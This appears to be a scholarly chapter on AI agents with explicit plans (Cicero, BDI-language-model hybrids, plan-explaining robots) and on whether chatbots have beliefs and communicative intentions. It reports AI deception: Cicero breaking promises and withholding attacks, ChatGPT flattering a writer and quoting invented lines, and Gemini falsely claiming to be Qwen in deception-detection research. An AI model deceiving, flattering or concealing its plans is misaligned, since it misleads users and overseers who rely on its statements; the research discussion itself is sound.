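Researchers have to search a language model's activations to find out whether it plans a rhyme, but some systems keep the plan outside the model, where people can read it. A separate component decides what to do, and the language model puts the decision into words. Earlier plan-based dialogue programs divided the work in much the same way, but their designers wrote the language rules by hand.

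The best-known system of this kind is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for "supply centres" on a map. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders at the same time. Players need allies because one player's units can support another's, but their agreements aren't binding.

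### From the board to a message

In one of the paper's illustrations, Cicero plays England and suggests to France that both order units into the English Channel, so that they block each other. France replies that it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic instead, to protect itself against Italy.

Cicero first predicts what France will do. A model trained on human games gives a probability, τ(*a*), to each action *a* that France might take, given the board and the conversation. Imitation alone is unreliable, because such a model can learn accidental links between what people write and what they do. Cicero therefore assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to play as people usually do. It looks for the policy π (a probability for each action) that maximises:

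*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ × *D*(π‖τ)

Here *u* is the player's expected value, *D* measures how far π departs from the human pattern τ, and λ weights that departure. If the other players' policies are fixed, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to the player. Cicero repeats this calculation for each player in turn until the predictions converge.

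Suppose that, after France's message, τ is 0.8 for the Mid-Atlantic and 0.2 for a surprise move into the Channel, and that λ is 1. If the surprise is worth 1 point more to France, its predicted probability rises to about 0.40, and if it is worth 3 points more, to about 0.83. Cicero therefore predicts that players will break their word when they have enough to gain, although it doesn't explicitly classify messages as lies.

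Cicero next chooses its own orders, picking those that do best against these predictions. In this example, these include moving from London to the North Sea. It also selects the action for France that is best for Cicero, considering only actions that would benefit France or that France is likely to take anyway. Here, that action is the move to the Mid-Atlantic. Bakhtin and colleagues call the two sets of actions together an "intent".

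The intent then goes to the dialogue model, a language model that Meta trained further on messages from 40,408 games. It produces a message that fits both moves: "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

To learn this skill, the model needed training messages labelled with intents. The orders players submitted were poor labels, since a sender might have lied or changed plans later. Meta's researchers therefore trained another model on games in which players seemed truthful. For each message, it estimated what the two players would have done if the conversation had stopped there. On a small test set, its labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

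Finally, each message must pass several filters. A group of 16 classifiers detects nonsense and caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter rejects messages that make the intended actions less likely. A third estimates how the other players would respond and rejects messages that would leave Cicero worse off, for example by revealing an attack.

| Part of Cicero | In the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
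| Board, conversation and predictions | France will probably go to the Mid-Atlantic | belief |
| Value function, learned by playing against itself | how good each position is for England | desire |
| Cicero's half of the intent | London to the North Sea | intention |
| The partner's half of the intent | Brest to the Mid-Atlantic | what Cicero hopes the partner will do |

Cicero can't carry out France's moves, so the partner's half of the plan isn't an intention in Bratman's sense. It is closer to intending *that* someone else succeed, as each of Grosz and Kraus's two cooks does for the other.

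The part of the plan that covers Cicero's own moves is not stable. Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. In another example, Cicero plays France and has offered to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero puts the probability that England will retreat at 85% and withdraws its own fleet as promised. If England refuses, Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

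This makes Cicero like the cautious agent in Tileworld, which reconsidered at every tick. Its earlier messages do influence its plans a little, because τ depends on the conversation. When Cicero chooses its own orders, it adds 0.003 × log τ(*a*) to the value of each action. If a human player who had made the same promises would be 100 times less likely to attack than to withdraw, this term lowers the value of attacking relative to withdrawing by only about 0.014. An advantage from attacking that was even slightly larger than this would outweigh the promise.

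### Winning and persuading

Meta entered Cicero in an online league without telling its opponents it was a program. Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

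Cicero scored well, but its scores don't measure how much its messages helped. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. The most successful version allowed only messages about moves. In it, these three copies gained 0.2 supply centres more than copies that sent random messages from old games. The 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so there may have been no benefit. By contrast, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. But copies of Cicero use the same models to predict one another, so they may have less need to talk than human players do.

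Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and a copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, however, so they would have won about 14 games even if every place had an equal chance. The comparison by country is more convincing, because Cicero averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

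To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating. A suggestion counted as successful if the receiver's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. Distrust may explain part of this difference, since the players knew that some opponents were programs and could usually identify them by the end of a game.

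The evidence about Cicero's honesty is mixed. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". Players in the 2024 study marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. However, they were poor judges of lies, correctly identifying only five in 2,276 messages from one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to compare messages with orders, and found that Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people did so to one another in 1.5%. Only about half of the broken commitments the program reported were real, and it couldn't detect betrayals of a general alliance.

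Cicero's design allows it to break a promise without having planned to. Its message to England can match its intent at the time, but a later message from Germany can change that intent, and nothing requires Cicero to tell England. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considers only how dialogue relates to the current turn's actions, not how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

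Cicero's dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters and dates from 2022, so its weakness at persuasion is a poor guide to what current models can do. Later designers have mostly kept planning separate from wording, but have used general-purpose language models in more parts of the system.

### BDI agents with language models

In their survey, Agiollo and Omicini sort the newer designs by which part of a BDI agent uses machine learning: beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They also classify programs whose designers never mention BDI. For example, many agents built around a language model keep a written description of their surroundings, which Agiollo and Omicini treat as a store of beliefs. They warn against "eliminativism", a trend towards dropping concepts such as belief and intention because a language model seems to work without them. They argue that dropping these concepts makes agents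 harder to engineer properly, an objection that doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs.

One design leaves the BDI agent in charge and enables it to converse. In *ChatBDI*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) add a language model to agents written in Jason without changing the agents' code. They call the BDI part the "intentional brain" and the language model a "language actuator", a device for producing speech.

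Language models can also help choose plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and the conditions for using a plan are written as ordinary sentences. A trained model checks whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's condition. An aircraft's agent could infer "The aircraft is behind schedule" from "North passed the beacon a minute late" without a programmer having to write a formula for lateness.

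Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting GenAI*, go further and have a language model write new plans for AgentSpeak(L) agents. Programmers then don't have to supply every plan in advance, but the agent may adopt a plan that none of them has checked.

Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, tested a hybrid agent with people. Their program, Lilobot, plays a bullied child so that new volunteers at a children's helpline can practise. The volunteer is supposed to build trust, clarify the child's story, agree on a goal, work towards it and close the conversation, and the child may leave if the volunteer skips steps.

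Suppose the volunteer types "How does that make you feel?" The language model matches this to one of 38 "intents", which are categories of message, not plans. The BDI rules then strengthen the child's belief that the volunteer can be trusted and select a reply with four sample wordings. The language model uses these samples and the child's current goal to write the answer. If the message fits no category, the program skips the rules, and the language model writes a reply without samples.

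Al Owayyed and colleagues first compared the parts separately. The language model identified all 14 intents in 12 sample messages, the older rule-based system identified 12, and four human coders identified a median of 13. Then 37 people recruited online spent 15 minutes with each version of Lilobot and rated each on scales from −3 to +3.

| Measure | With language model | Rules only | Probability that the hybrid is better |
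|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.975 |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.905 |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | 0.845 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.988 |

Twenty-six of the 37 preferred the hybrid. People found it more convincing, but the experiment didn't test whether they learned to counsel children better, which is the program's purpose.

The bypass also weakens the link between the child's words and its recorded state. If the language model has the child say that a teacher already knows about the bullying, the BDI rules do not store that belief, so a later reply that follows the rules could contradict what the child said.

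### Translating text into beliefs

Al Owayyed and colleagues advise against letting a language model control the BDI state directly. Language models aren't specifically trained to turn text into structured mental states, and formatting details or a negation in the prompt can affect their answers.

Negation shows how a translation can look correct and still be wrong. Suppose Ruth writes "I don't think the bus is running." A program could record either of these:

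- BEL(¬running): Ruth believes that the bus is not running.
- ¬BEL(running): Ruth does not believe that the bus is running.

Both formulas are well formed, but they lead to different behaviour. If Ruth believes there is no bus, a helpful program should suggest the bicycle. If she merely lacks the belief that there is one, it should check the timetable. In English the sentence usually has the first meaning, even though its word order resembles the second.

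*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that language models translating plans and requirements into formal logic usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. No study in the survey reports a rate of these errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. Asking the user to clarify ambiguous phrases and breaking long instructions into parts both help, but they don't eliminate the errors. Nobody has yet found a way to prove that a translation is correct.

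A standard vocabulary, such as the one in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), can help systems exchange beliefs and intentions. It can't prevent this kind of mistake, because Ruth's sentence has two translations in any vocabulary that includes belief and negation.

### A robot that chooses what to mention

A robot with an explicit plan still has to decide which parts of it to state. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) proposes that the robot should mention whatever brings an observer closest to understanding the plan. The robot has a probabilistic BDI model of itself and a second model, the "mirror", which represents its estimate of the observer's beliefs about the robot. The two models have the same structure but can have different probabilities.

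Suppose the robot has a definite plan, π*ᵣ*, and definite beliefs and goals, *b*. Let *P*ₕ stand for probabilities in the mirror. The gap between the robot and the observer is then −log *P*ₕ(π*ᵣ*, *b*), which is zero when the observer is certain of the right plan, beliefs and goals. The most informative statement, *o*, closes as much of the gap as possible. By Bayes' rule, the reduction is:

gain(*o*) = log *P*ₕ(*o* | π*ᵣ*) − log E[*P*ₕ(*o* | π)]

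The first term is how likely the robot is to make this statement given its actual plan. The second uses the average likelihood over all the plans the observer considers possible. A statement is therefore informative if it fits the actual plan and few others.

Suppose an observer meets a robot in a warehouse and considers four plans equally likely. Each plan has ten steps, and the robot is equally likely to mention any step of its plan. The statements below come from Persiani and Hellström's experiment, but the numbers are invented. The gain is in bits because the logarithms are base 2.

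| Statement | Plans that include it | *P*ₕ(*o* given π*ᵣ*) | Average | Gain | Probability of the right plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will navigate to the central corridor." | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 25% |
| "I will exit from the bottom door." | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 50% |
| "I will grab a red circle." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2 | 100% |

The robot should start with the red circle, although it will go to the corridor first. It will never choose a false statement, because the first probability would be 0 and the gain would be minus infinity.

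Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, tested this method with ten people. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot planned to collect two objects and leave by one of several doors. Participants saw one more statement at each step and guessed the robot's goal from three options, or said they didn't know. When the most informative statements came first, they were right 85% of the time after a fifth of the plan, or about two statements. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the robot started with its last step and worked backwards, and almost all of it when it started with its first step. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.04 and 0.0014).

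In automated tests on standard planning problems, working backwards was just as informative for the first tenth of the plan. The last steps usually achieve the goal, and an observer who knows the goal can work out much of the rest. Simply stating the goal first might therefore provide much of the benefit. The method also assumes that people reason about the robot with the same model the robot uses, and a study of ten participants choosing among three goals is a limited test of that assumption.

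The same measure can influence how a robot moves. Persiani and Hellström trained an agent to walk on cells of one colour in a tunnel, then rewarded it for making this preference obvious. It began to avoid other colours, but its chance of getting through without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87% at the strongest setting.

### Whether the words match the plan

An explicit intention is easy to inspect. Wongkamjan and colleagues could read Cicero's plans from its records, but had to ask people what they planned to do. An explicit intention also gives designers a place to add checks. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that language models only propose beliefs and plans, while other parts of the system apply explicit rules to determine whether to adopt, keep or revise them. For example, a rule could require a person's approval before a proposed goal becomes an intention.

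These checks cover what the system says only if its messages depend on the recorded plan, as Cicero's largely do. Experts judged Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents and 76% for one that also lacked information about the board.

The filter for mismatches caught 65% of them in a separate test and rejected 24% of all messages. If the two tests are comparable, about 3% of the messages that passed the filter would still have contradicted the plan, or roughly four of the 130 or so messages Cicero sent per game. Most of the rejected messages would have been consistent with the plan, so stricter filtering would probably discard even more good messages.

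The dialogue agents in *BEDA* (2025) receive explicit estimates of what the other player believes, and the paper reports failures in both the estimates and the messages. In one game, a keeper tries to mislead a burglar. The keeper's last message ignored the estimates it had received, so the burglar wasn't misled. One of the estimates was also wrong, because it implied that the burglar didn't know about a pouch he had opened himself. Someone who inspected the estimates would have misjudged what the burglar knew and wrongly expected the keeper to use them.

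Even if every message matches the current plan, messages may contradict one another as the conversation goes on. Keeping them consistent requires a rule for sticking to intentions or announcing changes. Cicero's designers could have made it keep a promised move unless an alternative was much better, or send England a correction whenever it dropped a promised move. Both rules would be easier to add to Cicero than to a language model without a separate plan, because a program can compare Cicero's old orders with its new ones.

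A system can also mislead by what it leaves out. The warehouse robot chooses statements that help the observer understand its plan, but Cicero's last filter rejects messages that would harm Cicero's position. Cicero's messages can therefore all match its plan and still leave England unaware of an attack.

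## Whether a chatbot has communicative intentions

Cicero's records show what it planned when it sent a message to England or France. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude usually has no separate plan that anyone can read, so it is harder to tell whether it is trying to convey anything. Some philosophers hold that it isn't, and that its words therefore have no meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, examine this argument using a simple case. A user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The argument runs:

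1. An utterance is meaningful only if whoever produced it had suitable communicative intentions.
2. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.
3. Therefore, what chatbots produce is not meaningful.

Emily Bender and colleagues came close to accepting the conclusion in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots". They wrote that readers find meaning in text from a language model because of their own grasp of language, and that this meaning is an illusion. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject premise 2. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that has beliefs and desires, makes assertions and asks questions. Stone and Stojnić reject premise 1. They think Claude's answer is an ordinary true sentence of English, whether or not Claude meant anything by it.

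One of Stone and Stojnić's reasons for rejecting the conclusion is that critics can call a chatbot's statements false only if its words have meanings. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them, claimed to be reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. Someone who accepts the conclusion could avoid calling these statements false and say only that ChatGPT produced text that readers tend to interpret as false claims. Stone and Stojnić find this cumbersome, but it is coherent, so they also need a direct argument against premise 1.

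### What makes a word mean something

Premise 1 comes from Grice, who hoped that communicative intentions would explain the meanings of words as well as what speakers mean. Later philosophers used intentions to explain even more. If someone writes "He noticed a weird racket in the closet," David Kaplan would say that the writer's intention determines whether "racket" is the word for a noise or the word for sports equipment. Intentions are also supposed to determine what "that" and "there" refer to in "That goes back there." If these views are right, nobody can even say which words Claude has produced without first identifying its intentions.

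Stone and Stojnić reply that this is wrong about people too. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "rats". She didn't intend to use the word "rats", yet she used it, and she loses the point because what she said is false. Psychologists explain that such slips happen because a concept activates several related words in memory, and the speaker occasionally says the wrong one.

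In another of their examples, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medicine at six. His watch shows four o'clock, so he points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives Jane the medicine at seven has followed Dr X's instructions, although Dr X intended neither that patient nor that time.

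According to Stone and Stojnić, which word someone has used depends on the item that the production process selected and the history that connects this item to earlier speakers. Waves that happen to leave the shape "Spain" in the sand don't meet these conditions, but a language model does, they argue, because it learned its words from people's text and represents them separately. In training, words such as "serve" tend to appear near one "racket" and words such as "din" near the other, which pushes the model's representations of the two apart.

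Pronouns are more difficult, because their reference changes from one occasion to the next. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," the pronoun refers to Phil if the second clause describes a result of the first, and to Stanley if the two clauses describe parallel events. As support, they cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan. They say that people still hear the mistake after the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, so the speaker's intention doesn't fix the reference.

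That example shows that an intention isn't always enough. Intentions may still play a part, because something has to determine whether the sentence about Phil describes a result or a parallel. For a human speaker, the obvious candidate is her intention. For a chatbot, Stone and Stojnić would have to rely on the surrounding text or on the process that produced the sentence, as they do for words.

Someone could also weaken premise 1 to the claim that words have meaning only within a practice that people maintain by communicating intentionally. The examples of the contestant and the doctor fit this claim, since both were trying to say *something*. But Claude's words come from that practice, so the weaker premise doesn't support the conclusion. Stone and Stojnić draw a comparison with a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. The case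 against premise 1 is therefore strong.

It also sets a low standard, as they acknowledge. A program that only paraphrased passages and stitched them together would produce meaningful text too. Whether Claude itself means anything by its sentence depends on premise 2.

### Scoring replies and committing to a message

Stone and Stojnić support premise 2 by describing how developers train chatbots. A program called a reward model learns from people's ratings to score possible replies, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score well. The reward model scores the text of a reply, not the proposition it expresses. Suppose Ruth asks whether the 11.20 or the 11.40 will get her to the lecture on time, and adds that she thinks it's the 11.20. If raters like replies that begin with "Yes", a chatbot might answer "Yes, it's the 11.40." The reply begins with "Yes" because people like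 agreement, even though nothing the word could convey here fits the rest of the reply.

The ratings also come from workers paid to compare replies, so they reflect what those workers generally prefer. They don't measure whether Ruth comes to believe something, or whether she does so by recognising an intention, as Grice's account requires.

A further argument contrasts Bratman's planners, who settle on a plan and mostly stop considering alternatives, with agents as engineers usually think of them, which choose whatever has the highest expected value. Suppose a reply that recommends the bus scores 7.0 and one that recommends cycling scores 6.9. Ruth then mentions that she enjoys fresh air, and the bus drops to 6.8 while cycling rises to 7.2. A system that always gives the best-scoring reply will now recommend cycling. It has not abandoned an intention, because it never had one beyond choosing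 that first reply. A friend who had set out to get Ruth onto the bus would either persist or notice that her own advice was changing. Stone and Stojnić cautiously conclude that, in line with premise 2, chatbots may well lack such intentions.

This is good evidence that developers don't train chatbots specifically to have communicative intentions, but a system can acquire states that nobody trained it to have. Smith and colleagues point out that one could describe every animal's goal as maximising its genetic fitness, although animals don't think about fitness. Similarly, a chatbot need not pursue the score used to train it. In the usual method, developers use the reward model only during training. The two pictures of deliberation also differ less sharply for a system that can't compare every possible conversation, since training might favour something that works like a commitment.

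Researchers have found a few internal states that guide the choice of a later word, such as a rhyme, but these states need not concern what any reader will believe. Better evidence would come from tests like Bratman's for the two bombers. If a chatbot intends Ruth to know that her bus is late, it should rephrase when she misunderstands, not mention the delay if she already knows, and avoid replies that would hide it.

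Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots come much closer to having communicative intentions when they retrieve documents or write out their reasoning before answering. They think these steps make the output more coherent, but that the same learned preferences still select it. This conclusion seems hasty for a chatbot that writes "find out whether she owns a bicycle, then recommend a route" and follows that plan over several turns. The plan persists, leaves the chatbot to work out how to carry it out, and rules out some replies, which is much of what Bratman requires of an intention.

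### The octopus under the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment, which Guerzhoy (2024) discusses as a subject for teaching in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. Two people send each other messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to send its own, which the people take to be from a human. But the octopus has never seen anything they write about. In the retelling in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), it can't understand instructions for building a coconut catapult because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Bender and Koller expect harder questions to expose the octopus.

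Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between linguistic forms and communicative intents, according to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023). A system trained only on text receives the forms without the intents, so they conclude that such training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", even if the octopus in their thought experiment is never exposed as an impostor. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which quotes this claim, accepts the proof on some common definitions of "meaning" but not on all.

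The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished the object a word refers to from the word's sense, which is roughly the way it presents that object. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) allows that a model's representations could carry something like sense even if they lack reference. A model might capture how "morning star" relates to "dawn", "planet" and "evening star" without any contact with Venus, the object "morning star" refers to.

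Critics also doubt that the octopus would learn so little. Researchers have matched representations learned from text with representations learned from images closely enough to retrieve visual concepts, which *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* takes as evidence of a shared structure. The octopus might therefore learn a lot about how coconuts relate to other things, though those relations alone wouldn't be enough to identify the things themselves. And if Andreas is right, predicting text can lead a model to represent its writers' intentions, which are the part of the link between language and intention that Bender and Koller think is missing.

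*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) supports a qualified version of their view. It concludes that any system trained only on the distribution of texts, without their context, learns a provably impoverished representation of speakers' intended meanings, however much it reads. For example, suppose everyone in one town who writes "The bus is late" wants to warn a friend, while everyone in another who writes it wants an excuse. If the two towns' messages are otherwise identical, a system cannot learn this difference by reading them. Real messages usually come with other text that gives some clues, so the result limits what a model can learn about intentions but does not show that it learns nothing.

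For Bender and Koller, fluent conversation is not enough evidence, and a system would need some access to what the words are about. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reads them as allowing that images and cooperation with people on shared tasks might make a difference. It agrees that the octopus lacks crucial information in the catapult case, but denies that this shows models in general can't understand. Many chatbots now learn from images as well as text, so the original argument no longer applies to them directly.

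### Ascribing states because they predict

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, question the idea of "real" understanding that such arguments rely on. Bender and Koller cite John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. From outside the room he seems to understand. van Dijk and colleagues reply that if a Chinese speaker took his place, an observer outside would see no difference. People can't observe other people's mental states either. They ascribe them because doing so is useful.

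Van Dijk and colleagues draw this pragmatist position from Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. If you see someone running towards a bus stop, you can explain this by her desire to catch the bus and predict that she will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about her nerves and muscles. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Rorty adds that a community is entitled to talk about mental states if this helps it achieve its goals.

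Dennett is also an interpretationist. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires *is* to behave in ways that make sense in light of them. Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes.

On these views, the evidence that a system has beliefs and intentions is that ascribing them predicts its behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe a programmer who says that Gemini, Google's chatbot, "thinks" he is using one software tool when he is using another. He corrects the prompt, and the answers improve. But a thermometer's behaviour also fits a simple account of what it believes, so Dennett requires that ascribing beliefs explain more than treating the system as a physical object or an artefact would. If assuming that a chatbot writes what usually comes next in such conversations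 predicts its replies just as well, there is no reason to add that it wants Ruth to know about the bus.

van Dijk and colleagues accept that the answer can differ between communities. A user may gain from saying that a chatbot "knows" something, while a scientist may decline to say so because it doesn't fit with theories that connect mental states to activity in the brain. They also mention that chatbots can give people consolation or a sense of relationship. These are different kinds of usefulness. Believing that a chatbot cares about you might be comforting even if it predicted the chatbot's replies badly, so comfort shouldn't count as evidence in the way that prediction does.

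### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Cappelen and Dever make their claim about ChatGPT itself. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a more limited claim about "language agents", which combine a language model with stored observations, goals and plans. They ask whether such agents have beliefs and desires in order to ask whether things can go well or badly for them.

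Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a biography and a file of memories, both in English. A language model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One inhabitant's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in her plans.

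Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of belief and desire and ask what each requires. The table summarises their verdicts.

| Theory | What it takes to have beliefs or desires | Do Smallville's agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | tending to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | yes |
| Interpretationism | behaving in ways that make sense given those beliefs and desires | yes |
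| Representationalism | having internal representations with the right content and the right effects | yes |
| Functionalism based on common sense | having states that play the roles people ordinarily give to belief and desire | yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | also tending to have certain conscious experiences | borderline, if they aren't conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | tending to feel pleasure when it seems that one has got what one wanted | no, if they aren't conscious |
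| Psychofunctionalism | having states that play the roles science finds in human thinking | perhaps not |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against the theories that require consciousness. They say people could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether the aliens were conscious.

The conclusion about representationalism is the most surprising, because representationalism concerns a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Jerry Fodor required states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. A sentence in an agent's memory file seems to meet all three conditions. It is in English and affects what the agent does next.

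But the sentence may get its meaning from English speakers rather than from the agent. Stone and Stojnić would agree that it is meaningful but deny that this shows anything about a mind. A shopping list in a robot's memory is meaningful too. The important question is whether the agent uses the sentence as a belief, for example by dropping "Isabella is free on Friday" when Isabella says she is busy and then changing every plan that relied on it. The word "desire" in the file is weak evidence on its own, just as the label "BDI" is on older programs.

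The argument also concerns belief and desire, so it doesn't establish communicative intentions. The party planner comes closer to having them than a plain chatbot, because she keeps a plan throughout the day and her invitations serve it. To show that she intended to *tell* the others about the party, one would also need evidence that she keeps track of who knows about it and relies on them to recognise her invitations as invitations.

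### Whose belief a statement contradicts

On the role-play view, a chatbot's apparent beliefs and intentions belong to the character it is playing, not to the model. If a belief disappears when the chatbot changes roles, it was only the character's. The model is a better candidate for holding a belief that affects every role it plays.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a version of this test while studying detectors for AI deception. In one scenario from an honesty evaluation, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a possible security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were. It also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When told to stop role-playing, it almost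 always identified itself as Google's model. Smith and colleagues doubt that it ever believed it was guarding documents.

They got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini said it was Qwen, and ordinary requests seldom got it to say otherwise. If Gemini still believed it was Gemini, this was a lie. If the prompt had changed its belief, the answer was false but honest. If Gemini was playing a part, the answer may have been neither. Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that its belief changed, partly because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. But that instruction makes clear that Qwen is a role, and "You are Qwen" doesn't, so a model that followed instructions closely could respond differently to the two prompts without believing it was Qwen in either case.

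People's beliefs are usually stable enough that an observer can identify a lie by comparing two statements. A chatbot's apparent beliefs can change with a single sentence in the prompt, so it may be unclear which belief, if any, a statement contradicts.

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps an observer work out the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and so infer what it believes from what it does. With chatbots, observers know neither the beliefs nor the desires, and even the actions are mostly statements. If Ruth says that no buses are running and then walks to the bus stop, her walk is good evidence that she was lying. A chatbot that only talks gives no such evidence, though one that can also buy tickets might.

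Two possible solutions still leave it difficult to establish what a model believes or intends. Developers can train a model on many documents that present an invented fact as true, but they must then check whether it believes the fact, using much the same tests as before. When a model reasons in writing, the reasoning sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive, which is strong evidence. But Smith and colleagues warn that written reasoning isn't always faithful to what the model does, and that later models may deceive without writing down any such intention.

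### How people work out what someone believes

People routinely ascribe beliefs to others without inspecting their brains. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tests an account of how they do it. According to its model, LaBToM, people assume that others act more or less rationally and infer their beliefs and goals from their actions.

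The experiment used animations of a player in a maze who wants one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. The keys may be in any of two or three closed boxes, and the player may or may not know which. Across 20 scenarios, 42 people wrote sentences about what the player believed, such as "The player believes box 1 may contain a blue key or a red key." After exclusions, 469 sentences remained. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, then watched the animations and rated a selection of the sentences from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to be true. One group judged the player's current beliefs, and the other judged what the player had believed at the start.

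LaBToM first uses a language model to translate each sentence into a formula about probabilities. "The player believes there is a key in box 1" becomes the claim that the player gives this a probability of at least 0.75. For "might" the threshold is 0.20, and for "must" it is 0.95. LaBToM then works out which beliefs would explain the player's moves. It assumes that the probability of an action *a*, given beliefs *b* and a goal *g*, follows this rule:

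*P*(*a* | *b*, *g*) ∝ exp(−β × *Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the expected cost of reaching the goal after action *a*, and β measures how reliably the player chooses the action with the lower expected cost. Suppose a key must be in box 2 or box 3, the boxes are in opposite directions, and a step the wrong way adds 2 to the cost. If β is 1, a player will step towards box 2 with a probability of about 0.88 if they believe the key is there, and about 0.12 if they believe it is in box 3. If both beliefs were equally likely at first, one step towards box 2 raises the probability that the player believes the key is there to about 0.88, and a second step raises it to about 0.98.

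The next table shows how closely several models matched people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Version in which the player can't plan to fetch keys | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Version in which the player's beliefs are always true | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
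| GPT-4o, best result | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best result | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The two reduced versions did much worse, so people seem to allow for both plans with several steps and false beliefs. Ying and colleagues chose LaBToM's thresholds to fit these same ratings, which could have inflated the correlation. But even with the worst-fitting thresholds within a range around values from earlier research, the correlation was still 0.71. The two language models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

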